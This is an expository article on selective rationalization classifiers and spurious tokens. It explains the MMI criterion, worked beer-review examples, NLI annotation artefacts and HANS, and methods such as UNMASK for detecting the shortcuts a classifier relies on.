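# Spurious tokens and out-of-distribution generalisation in classifiers that predict from selected rationales

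## How a classifier predicts from selected tokens

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review. Most current ones are neural networks that read the whole text, and their output doesn't show which words decided the label. A rationale classifier has two modules. The selector picks a small subset of the input's tokens (roughly, its words and punctuation marks), called the rationale, and the predictor outputs a label from the rationale alone. The design was originally meant to let readers check which tokens the label was based on. It later gained a second use, because a predictor that never receives the irrelevant part of a text might keep its accuracy better when the data change, depending on which tokens the selector picks.

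Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained both modules from labels alone, with no human-marked rationales. They called the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder", and some later papers use "extractor" for the selector.

### One beer review

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The reviewer describes its look, smell, palate (the feel in the mouth) and overall impression in turn. The task is to predict whether the smell score is positive, which it is in this case. In the smell passage, the reviewer describes "lots of barnyaardy funk with tons of earthy aromas", then grass and lemon peel. In the palate passage, the reviewer mentions funk again, along with sourness and citrus, and in the closing line calls the beer "nice and crisp with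 good drinkability".

A person asked for the evidence would mark the passage about smell. The selector takes the entire review as input, computes a probability of keeping each token, and uses that probability to sample a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). If training has gone well, the selector keeps the passage about smell, and the predictor outputs "positive" from a dozen words describing funk and grass.

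In symbols, the input is $X = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$, where each $x_t$ is the vector that represents one token. The selector outputs a binary mask $M = (m_1, \dots, m_l)$ with every $m_t$ either 0 or 1, and the rationale is

$$Z = M \odot X = (m_1x_1, \dots, m_lx_l).$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, so a kept token stays unchanged and a dropped token becomes a vector of zeros. The predictor maps $Z$ to a prediction of the label $Y$.

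The selector and predictor are hard to train together because the selector gets feedback only through the predictor's errors, while the predictor can learn only from the tokens the selector chooses. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem. A hard choice between 0 and 1 also has no useful gradient. Lei and colleagues dealt with this by sampling masks and making those with a low training loss more probable. Many later implementations instead use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which adds random noise to each token's "keep" and "drop" scores and picks the option with the larger noisy score. The backward pass treats this hard decision as if it were a smooth function of the scores.

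### The maximum mutual information criterion

What should the selector aim for? The usual answer is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion: choose the rationale that is most informative about the label,

$$\max_{M} I(Y;Z), \qquad I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty before the rationale is known, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The selector does not affect $H(Y)$, so maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising $H(Y \mid Z)$.

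Computing $H(Y \mid Z)$ directly would require the true probability $p(Y \mid Z)$ of each label given each rationale, which nobody has. The predictor supplies an estimate $q(Y \mid Z)$, and its average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid Z)] = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,q(Y \mid Z))\big].$$

The second part measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when they match. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, and training the predictor tightens the bound. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and the rationale points to the right label nine times in ten. A predictor that gives the indicated label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.47 bits, which equals $H(Y \mid Z)$, and the mutual information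 is 0.53 bits. An underconfident predictor that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.80 bits on the same rationale. The quality of the approximation therefore depends on the predictor, and a poorly trained one can make an informative rationale look useless.

(The 2016 original predicted numerical ratings and minimised squared error, so the mutual-information reading fits the later classification versions better.)

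Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Breaking Free from MMI* that MMI is still the most widely used criterion but has a weakness. If four fifths of a candidate rationale is real evidence and the rest is noise, the predictor may already get the label right. Replacing the noise with the missing evidence then barely lowers the loss, so the selector gets almost no training signal to make that change. Training can therefore settle on an incomplete rationale.

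### Penalties for length and scatter

Left to itself, MMI has no reason to drop anything, because the full review is always at least as informative as a part of it. Lei and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the prediction loss:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The first term counts the selected tokens. The second counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, which discourages scattered selection. With $\lambda_2$ set to $2\lambda_1$, selecting an isolated word in the middle of a review adds $5\lambda_1$ to the penalty (one token and two switches). Extending a selected phrase by one word adds only $\lambda_1$, so the selector ends up choosing phrases.

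The first term is hard to tune, since the length that results depends on how the penalty trades off against the prediction loss. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, replaced it with a penalty on the distance from a chosen share $s$ of the text:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t - s \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

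With $s$ at 10 percent, a 150-token review should yield about 15 selected tokens. *Invariant Rationalization* uses a stricter alternative on beer reviews, in which the selector chooses only the starting point of a single window of 10, 20 or 30 tokens. All these versions constrain the number or arrangement of the selected tokens, but none distinguishes 15 tokens about palate from 15 tokens about smell.

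### What the design guarantees

A token outside the rationale cannot contribute to the prediction through its own content, because its vector is set to zero before the predictor runs. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. It holds only if the mask is applied before any layer mixes the tokens. Dai and Goebel, who built their modules from the language model BERT, meet this condition by multiplying the token embeddings by the mask before they add position information. Running the whole review through BERT and masking the output would lose the guarantee, because the vector for a selected token such as "funk" would already contain information about its neighbours.

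Dropped text can also affect the prediction through the selector. The selector processes the full input, so its choice of tokens can carry information about the text it drops. In the extreme case, known as degeneration, the selector uses meaningless tokens to encode the label, and the classifier learns to decode them.

The design does not ensure that the selector picks the right tokens. In the gueuze review, the palate passage and the closing line both tend to accompany a good smell score. If either predicts that score well enough in the training data, a selector trained with MMI may pick it and leave out the smell passage.

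### Plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale can be judged on plausibility or faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to people, which most experiments measure as overlap with the tokens that people mark. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what the model used.

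An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows that a rationale can be faithful without being plausible. They inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of IMDB film reviews so that the mark matched the label in 90 percent of cases in one half of the training data and in 70 percent in the other. A standard classifier trained with MMI then included the inserted mark in its rationale for 78 percent of the test reviews. A comma is an implausible rationale because no person would accept it as evidence that a film is good. It can still be a faithful one, because the predictor received the comma as input and the comma had predicted the label in training.

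Such a rationale is useful because it shows a developer that something is wrong with the model. The opposite combination, a convincing but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on such an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that "inherently interpretable" models are faithful, and the warning applies here. The predictor cannot use unselected tokens, but selection is only weak evidence that it used a token, since it may rely heavily on one selected token and ignore the next. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and testing it without reference to human judgement, because agreement with people measures plausibility.

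### Three ways the test data can differ

"Distribution shift" covers several changes that make different demands on a rationale classifier.

In a correlation shift, the texts look much the same as in training, but a spurious token no longer goes with the label as it did, so the selector needs to leave that token out. In beer reviews, this could happen with beers that smell wonderful but feel thin in the mouth. The punctuation experiment is a severe case, because the inserted mark matched the label in only 10 percent of one part of the test data and 30 percent of the other, reversing the relation seen in training. The MMI classifier scored 78.9 percent on development data in which the mark carried no information, and 72.3 percent on the test data. A predictor that used only the mark would have scored between 10 and 30 percent on the test data, so the MMI classifier must have used other selected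 words as well.

Domain shift is a change in the kind of text, with the same task. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, moved from beer reviews to hotel reviews: the question is still whether the writer was pleased with some aspect, but the evidence is now about bathrooms and bus stops. Leaving out spurious beer words does little good if the selector cannot recognise the hotel words that matter. (Bao and colleagues did not expect it to, and gave their model 200 labelled hotel reviews per aspect.)

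The last kind is irrelevant text added to the input, such as a paragraph about slow delivery pasted into the gueuze review. The original evidence is still there, and its meaning hasn't changed. The design should help most directly here, because the prediction stays the same if the selector skips the addition and selects the same tokens as before. But the selector also processes the added text, so it may select some of it or change which tokens it selects from the original review.

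### The beer and hotel reviews

Much of the research on rationale classifiers uses the same two collections. One consists of beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) gathered 1,586,259 of them in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Each review has separate scores for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression (many papers write "appearance", "aroma" and "palate" for look, smell and feel). About 1,000 reviews also have human labels that state which aspect each sentence discusses. Crowd workers' labels were hardly better than random, so McAuley and colleagues hired two people who could answer questions about beer. These two agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement).

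The labels cover whole sentences, so a selector counts as correct if it picks "the" from the smell sentence but not if it picks "funky" from the closing line.

The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor and have scores for location, service and cleanliness. Bao and colleagues had five students mark individual tokens in 200 reviews per aspect, half positive and half negative, and told them to highlight short, coherent passages that were sufficient to support the label. The students marked 13 to 18 tokens in reviews of about 150 tokens, or roughly a tenth of the text. Chang and colleagues set the same share as their target for both collections in 2019.

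For classification, researchers usually turn the scores into two classes and drop the middle: at most 0.4 is negative and at least 0.6 positive for beer (on a scale from 0 to 1), below 3 is negative and above 3 positive for hotels. The 2019 experiments had these sizes:

| Aspect | Training reviews per class | Marked reviews, positive | Marked reviews, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 16,890 | 923 | 13 |
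| Beer: smell | 15,169 | 848 | 29 |
| Beer: palate | 13,652 | 785 | 20 |
| Hotel: location | 7,236 | 104 | 96 |
| Hotel: service | 50,742 | 101 | 98 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 75,049 | 97 | 99 |

The marked beer reviews are almost all positive. A classifier that always answered "positive" would be right on 98.6 percent of the reviews marked for look, so accuracy on this set is nearly useless, and plausibility scores from it provide almost no evidence about negative reviews.

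The beer scores are also strongly correlated. Lei and colleagues reported an average correlation between aspects of 63.5 percent and a maximum of 79.1 percent, between taste and the overall score. They expected this to confuse their model, so they removed much of the correlation before training. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its score from the other four, then kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with the largest prediction errors. They excluded taste because its correlation with the overall score was still above 50 percent after filtering. On the filtered data, 96 percent of the words their better selector picked for look were in sentences about look. The equivalent figures were 95 percent for smell and 80 percent for palate. These results helped establish the method, but they come from data in which the other aspects predicted the label much less well than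 in the full set of reviews. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues instead trained on the reviews with the highest correlations, where a passage about the wrong aspect can predict the score nearly as well as one about the right aspect.

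## Why training favours tokens that later fail

Chang and colleagues' *Invariant Rationalization* reduces the problem of correlated beer scores to a few binary variables, so that one can calculate exactly what the MMI criterion rewards.

### An example with binary variables

Let $Y$ be the smell score, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let $X_1$ be 1 if the passage about smell is favourable, which it is in half of the reviews, and 0 otherwise. Chang and colleagues treat $X_1$ as the cause of $Y$, and the two agree in 90 percent of cases. Let $X_2$ be 1 if the closing line about the beer as a whole is favourable, and 0 otherwise. Someone who liked the smell tends to sum up the beer kindly, so $Y$ causes $X_2$, and these two also agree in 90 percent of cases.

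By Bayes' rule, the closing line is exactly as good a guide to the score as the smell passage:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X_2{=}1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9 = P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}1).$$

Either one leaves $H(Y \mid Z)$ at 0.47 bits. If the rationale has room for only one passage, MMI has no reason to prefer the smell passage, and more data would not break the tie, because the true probabilities are equal. (Chang and colleagues add a third variable for the palate passage, with no direct link to the label. It copies the other two when they agree and is random when they disagree, which is enough to make it match the label 90 percent of the time as well.)

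We can now apply the trained classifier to a flipped test set, in which $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ only 10 percent of the time and $X_1$ is as reliable as before.

| Rationale | $H(Y \mid Z)$ in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on flipped set | Loss on flipped set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 0.47 bits | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.26 bits | 90% | 50% | 1.39 bits |
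| $X_2$ only | 0.47 bits | 90% | 10% | 3.00 bits |

The middle row takes some explaining. In training, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both right in 81 percent of reviews, both wrong in 1 percent, and in disagreement in the other 18 percent. A disagreement leaves the predictor with nothing better than a coin toss, so its accuracy is 81 + 9 = 90 percent, no higher than with $X_1$ alone. The loss does fall, because when the two passages agree the predictor can be 98.8 percent sure of the label:

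$$H(Y \mid X_1, X_2) = 0.82 \times 0.095 + 0.18 \times 1 \approx 0.26 \text{ bits}.$$

On the flipped set, the two passages agree in only 18 percent of reviews, and they are wrong in half of those. The predictor guesses at random on the remaining 82 percent, so its overall accuracy is 50 percent. Its loss is higher than the 1 bit it would get by always giving each label a probability of one half, because it is still very confident when the passages agree.

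Adding the spurious passage to a rationale that already contains the right one therefore improves the training objective by 0.21 bits. A length penalty can cancel that gain, but it applies equally to both passages. Validation accuracy doesn't help a developer choose between the three classifiers, because they all score 90 percent on held-out reviews from the training source.

The 50 percent figure also depends on an exact tie between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in training. If $X_2$ agreed with the label 91 percent of the time in training, the best predictor would follow $X_2$ whenever the two disagreed. Its output would then always equal $X_2$, and it would score 10 percent on the flipped set even though its rationale contained the correct evidence. At 89 percent, it would always follow $X_1$ and score 90 percent. Real classifiers weigh many tokens at once and rarely switch so abruptly, but the calculation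 shows that a small change in the training statistics can greatly change accuracy on the flipped set.

What does this imply for selecting few tokens? A full-text classifier has both passages and scores 50 percent on the flipped set. A rationale classifier limited to one passage scores 90 or 10, depending on which it selects. If it picks by chance, as MMI permits here, it averages 50 percent, the same as the full-text classifier. A short rationale is an advantage only if something makes the selector prefer $X_1$. (Chang and colleagues get that preference by comparing training environments in which the reliability of $X_2$ differs.)

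### How a token comes to predict the label

In the example, the label produces the misleading text. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two other origins of spurious correlations, a common cause and biased sampling. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) builds on that account and tests all three.

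Veitch and colleagues illustrate a common cause with a classifier that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review gets. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be more willing to click "helpful". Positive words then predict helpfulness, even though changing "Bad shoes!" to "Great shoes!" would not make a review more useful. They illustrate biased sampling with a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, words typical of horror will predict a high rating in the collection but not among films in general.

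Both correlations can disappear without any word changing its meaning. Books may be rare in the training data but common after deployment, or the classifier may have to rate all films, not only popular ones.

The direction of cause and effect is a less reliable guide to which tokens are spurious than the beer example suggests. Veitch and colleagues treat a film's star rating as the cause of the review text, because the reviewer forms an opinion before writing. On that view, the label also causes the passage about a beer's smell. So a token that the label generates need not be spurious, and the practical question is whether its relation to the label will hold when the distribution changes.

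Grunenwald and colleagues built each origin into three datasets: book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles in four topics, and film descriptions labelled thriller or romance. For the label-generated version, they inserted a word that matched the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". For the common cause, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. For biased sampling, they only chose which texts to keep, so that, for instance, most thrillers in training had short descriptions and most romances had long ones. They then reversed the relation completely in the test data. The table gives the percentage accuracy of standard training before and after the reversal.

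| Origin of the cue | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 81.4 → 11.7 | 81.0 → 41.7 | 81.2 → 14.7 |
| Common cause | 86.9 → 50.1 | 86.2 → 24.4 | 74.0 → 62.2 |
| Biased sampling | 84.3 → 54.4 | 92.6 → 75.6 | 79.4 → 20.9 |

Accuracy falls in all nine cases, and in four it ends below chance (50 percent for two classes, 25 for four). The cues differ between rows, so readers can't use the table to rank the origins by danger. The results are also close to a worst case, because the reversal is total and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

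Another test from the same work helps to explain when training relies on the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped some of the training labels at random before inserting the label-matched word, which made the real evidence less reliable but left the word as reliable as before. Standard training scored 41.2 percent on the reversed book reviews when no labels were flipped and 6.1 percent when a quarter were.

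The other test used real biographies, and the classifier had to tell two professions apart. Gender matched profession in 99 percent of one half of the training data and 80 percent of the other half. When this link was reversed, accuracy was 8.4 percent for attorneys against paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, and 77.3 percent for rappers against paralegals. The five most similar pairs averaged 28.3 percent and the five least similar 58.4 percent, because training gains more from a shortcut when the real evidence is harder to use. Similarity doesn't fully explain the results, since some similar pairs did better than others.

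### Negation and word overlap in language inference

Much of the early evidence that text classifiers learn such shortcuts comes from natural language inference, the task of labelling whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To build the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The resulting cues are label-generated because the workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label.

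Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0 percent right on SNLI and about 53 percent on MultiNLI, although the task should be close to impossible without the premise. Always giving the most common label yields about 35 percent. The workers who wrote the hypotheses often made a contradiction by negating the premise, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of that label. For entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal"), and for neutral they added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits match the single example in the SNLI instructions, in which the entailed sentence mentions animals outdoors and the neutral one has puppies running "to catch a stick". "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many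 of the original photographs showed dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues called these cues annotation artefacts. They then tested three stronger models that received both sentences. The best scored 86.5 percent on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4 percent on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7 percent on the rest. Some of that gap may arise because the remaining examples are harder for any reader, but 72.7 percent is a better estimate than 86.5 of the model's accuracy without help from the artefacts.

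In natural language inference, negation can predict the contradiction label almost perfectly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every training example containing the words "nobody is" had the label contradiction. In a standard split of MultiNLI, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combine a negation word with entailment, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). A classifier that got all of them wrong would lose 0.7 points of training accuracy.

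Some shortcuts involve more than one word. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples fit that rule and 261 contradict it. The 261 are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, and a model can handle those with the negation shortcut.

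The HANS test set contains sentence pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". It also covers two narrower versions of the rule, for hypotheses that copy a continuous stretch of the premise or a complete clause of it. BERT scored 84 percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS pairs where the correct answer was "not entailed", it scored between 4 and 16 percent depending on the version of the rule, with chance at 50. It scored 0 when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers scored just 76 percent on HANS, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not following the rule.

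McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8 percent of the original number, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100 percent, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. The improvement only partly carried over to kinds of sentence missing from the added examples. When they withheld all passive sentences whose correct answer was entailment, BERT got every one of those wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining examples, namely that a passive premise means "not entailed".

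The HANS scores may also exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares them with scores on ordinary MultiNLI pairs that have high word overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model related to BERT, scored 56.2 percent on the HANS pairs and 93.6 percent on the MultiNLI pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

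The two shortcuts pose different problems for rationale selection. If a selector picked "nobody" and skipped the premise, a reader of the rationale would notice immediately. With word overlap, the selected words "doctor", "paid" and "actor" are the same ones a person would mark, but the predictor combines them wrongly, so changing the selection can't fix the mistake.

### What counts as a spurious token

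Researchers agree that the word "nobody" should not determine the label by itself, but they disagree about why and about which other words the same objection applies to. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several definitions of "spurious" in use. Under one, a feature is spurious if it correlates with a label for no apparent reason; under another, if it works for particular examples but not in general. The broadest definition counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

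Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the broad definition of a spurious token in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a real test of language understanding no single feature should carry information about the label, so with two classes $P(Y \mid x_i)$ should be 0.5 for every word $x_i$, including "amazing" in film reviews. The word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the combination of words. Its correlation with praise reflects how often people use it to praise films.

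They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose the person collecting the data discards negative examples containing a certain word with probability $r$. Among the examples that remain, the word goes with the positive label with probability

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

When $r$ is 0.1, this is 0.526. A sample of 100 examples is too small to distinguish that from chance, but in 10,000 examples it is more than five standard errors from 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias, but makes it easier for a model to learn.

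Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this puts very different words in one class. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, but it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. A correlation between a word and a label is a threat when the label is invariant to that word.

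Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Balancing the data so that pizza and sushi get equal praise removes the correlation for "pizza", but "delicious" still predicts a positive label. To make both the adjective and the negation uninformative, writers would have to express half of all positive opinions as negated negatives ("wasn't disappointing"). Even then, inserting or deleting "not" would change the sentiment. Correlations alone therefore can't identify the spurious words, and Eisenstein concludes that someone has to supply knowledge of the task.

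Joshi and colleagues make the distinction measurable with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the feature's label. A director's name in a film review is low on both probabilities. For example, a sentence that calls the new Spielberg film brilliant is still praise without his name. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. In their example, the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow". If "not" is replaced with a blank, nobody can tell what the label should be.

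Irrelevant and necessary features need different remedies. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a feature from a model's internal representation worked when the feature was irrelevant but did significant damage when it was necessary. A selector that avoided every word with an unstable correlation would do similar damage, because it would drop "not" and keep "good".

The dispute is partly about aims. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately. Someone building a rationale classifier usually wants accurate classification, and under the broad definition nearly every useful rationale would consist of spurious tokens. The narrower view gives more usable advice, which is to leave out "Spielberg" and keep "not" together with the words it modifies, but it requires a judgement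 about each task. For example, Veitch and colleagues note that whether genre is a reasonable basis for predicting a film's rating depends on the application.

### The part played by the training objective

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) attributes reliance on shortcuts partly to the way most classifiers learn, as well as to the data. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of the label given the text, $p(y \mid x)$. If a shortcut is enough to classify most training examples confidently, the loss on those examples becomes nearly flat and provides little gradient for learning the real evidence. The remaining gradient comes from the minority of examples where the shortcut fails, which the model can simply memorise.

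A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the text given the label. For text, Li and colleagues train a language model from scratch with a special token for the class at the start of each sequence. To classify a new text, they run the model once per class and choose the class that makes the whole text most probable. Because the model must predict every word, a shortcut can't bring its loss close to zero.

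Their text experiment uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label. They report average accuracy and accuracy on the group of comments where the classifier does worst. The table shows both, in percent, for the same model trained with three different objectives.

| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
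|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The middle row shows that learning to predict text helps only when the prediction depends on the label. Li and colleagues also tracked the gradients during training. The discriminative model's gradient on majority examples soon vanished, while the generative model's gradient stayed roughly level on both majority and minority examples.

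The gain is smaller against stronger discriminative models. One with a more common architecture reached 53.3 percent on the worst group, and 58.1 percent when trained with equal numbers from each class. Compared with the class-balanced model, the generative classifier is 3.3 points better on the worst group and about 10 points worse on average. CivilComments is also the only text dataset among the five main benchmarks, and none of the text models started from a pretrained model, as most classifiers in practice do. In a simulation, Li and colleagues found that the advantage depends on how reliable the real evidence is. When they made that evidence noisier, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data.

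The beer example shows why changing the objective can't fully solve the problem. A generative classifier that learned the training distribution perfectly would know how often each combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ occurs with each label. Bayes' rule would then give the same $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$ that a perfect discriminative classifier learns, so the generative classifier would also score 50 percent on the flipped set. The generative objective can help when a model neglects evidence that would have been sufficient. But in the beer example, $X_2$ carries additional information about the training labels, and any method that fits those labels as well as possible will use it.

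## Finding the spurious tokens a classifier relies on

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a spurious token has to check whether the token predicts the label in the data and whether the trained model uses it. Counting how often the token occurs with each label is enough for the first check. The second requires experiments on the model, because the model may not use a strong correlation or may depend on a rare one.

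In MultiNLI, the word "never" is one of the signs of contradiction. Suppose BERT receives the premise "The shop opens every Sunday" and the hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays", and predicts "contradiction". It may have compared the two sentences, or it may have relied on "never" alone. The prediction is right either way, so accuracy on such pairs can't show which it did.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both checks.

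### Searching the data for patterns

They took 5,000 MultiNLI training examples, with equal numbers for each label, and showed them to the language model GPT-4o in batches of 40, without the labels. For each batch, they asked GPT-4o for up to five surface patterns that should not matter to the task, each written as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. The code for negation splits the hypothesis at the spaces and looks for any of 21 words, including "never", "no", "not" and "don't".

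Because the patterns are code, running them on the whole dataset takes almost no compute, and anyone can see what they match. For example, the negation pattern misses "nobody", which is not on its list, and "Never" with a capital letter. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each line of code against its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. Ravuru and Srivastava then removed failures and near-duplicates, which left 172 of the original 625 candidates.

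They then tested every pattern against every label. The odds ratio measures the strength of each link. The negation pattern matches 31.6 percent of contradictions and, as the published odds ratio implies, 13.9 percent of the other pairs:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{0.316/0.684}{0.139/0.861} = 2.86.$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link. (The introduction to *UNMASK* gives the 2.86 for "never" alone, but the tables give it for the whole list of words.)

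Fisher's exact test supplies the probability of a link at least this strong if pattern and label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 such tests, and a threshold of 0.05 would let about 26 through by luck even if no link were real. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

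$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

Accepting only the first $k$ results keeps the expected share of false ones among them to about 5 percent. The effective threshold was 0.004. Ravuru and Srivastava also required each link to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and to pass again on the 30 percent of examples they had held back. They ranked the remaining links by a combination of odds ratio, coverage (the share of the label's examples that the pattern matches) and precision (the share of matches that have the label), and kept the top ten.

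### Testing the model with edited examples

The first check that involves a classifier uses examples where the cue points to the wrong label. For instance, "The shop is always shut on Sundays" followed by "The shop never opens on Sundays" is an entailment, although "never" is a cue for contradiction. If BERT predicts contradiction more often for such pairs than for pairs without a negation word, it may be relying on the cue. All ten patterns passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa, so it eliminated none of them. Passing is also weak evidence that a model relies on the cue, since negated sentences may simply be harder to classify.

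The main test removes the cue and keeps the meaning. GPT-4o might rewrite the hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays" as "The shop stays shut on Sundays", which still contradicts the premise that the shop opens every Sunday. The pattern's own code confirms that the listed words have gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure the change in the model's probability for the label that the cue predicts:

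$$\Delta p = p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{original pair}).$$

A model that interpreted both versions correctly would give them about the same probability. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. For the negation pattern, BERT's probability fell by an average of 7.9 points across 421 original examples with accepted edits.

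By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same patterns in all three of its training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
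| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words of opposite sense ("all", "none") | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the feature. The general point is sound, but this row supports it weakly. The test had only 27 original examples, and the average drop was almost as large as for negation, so the result is better treated as inconclusive. The difference between the models is more convincing, because the same edits that changed BERT's probability barely changed RoBERTa's, although RoBERTa still used the general negation pattern.

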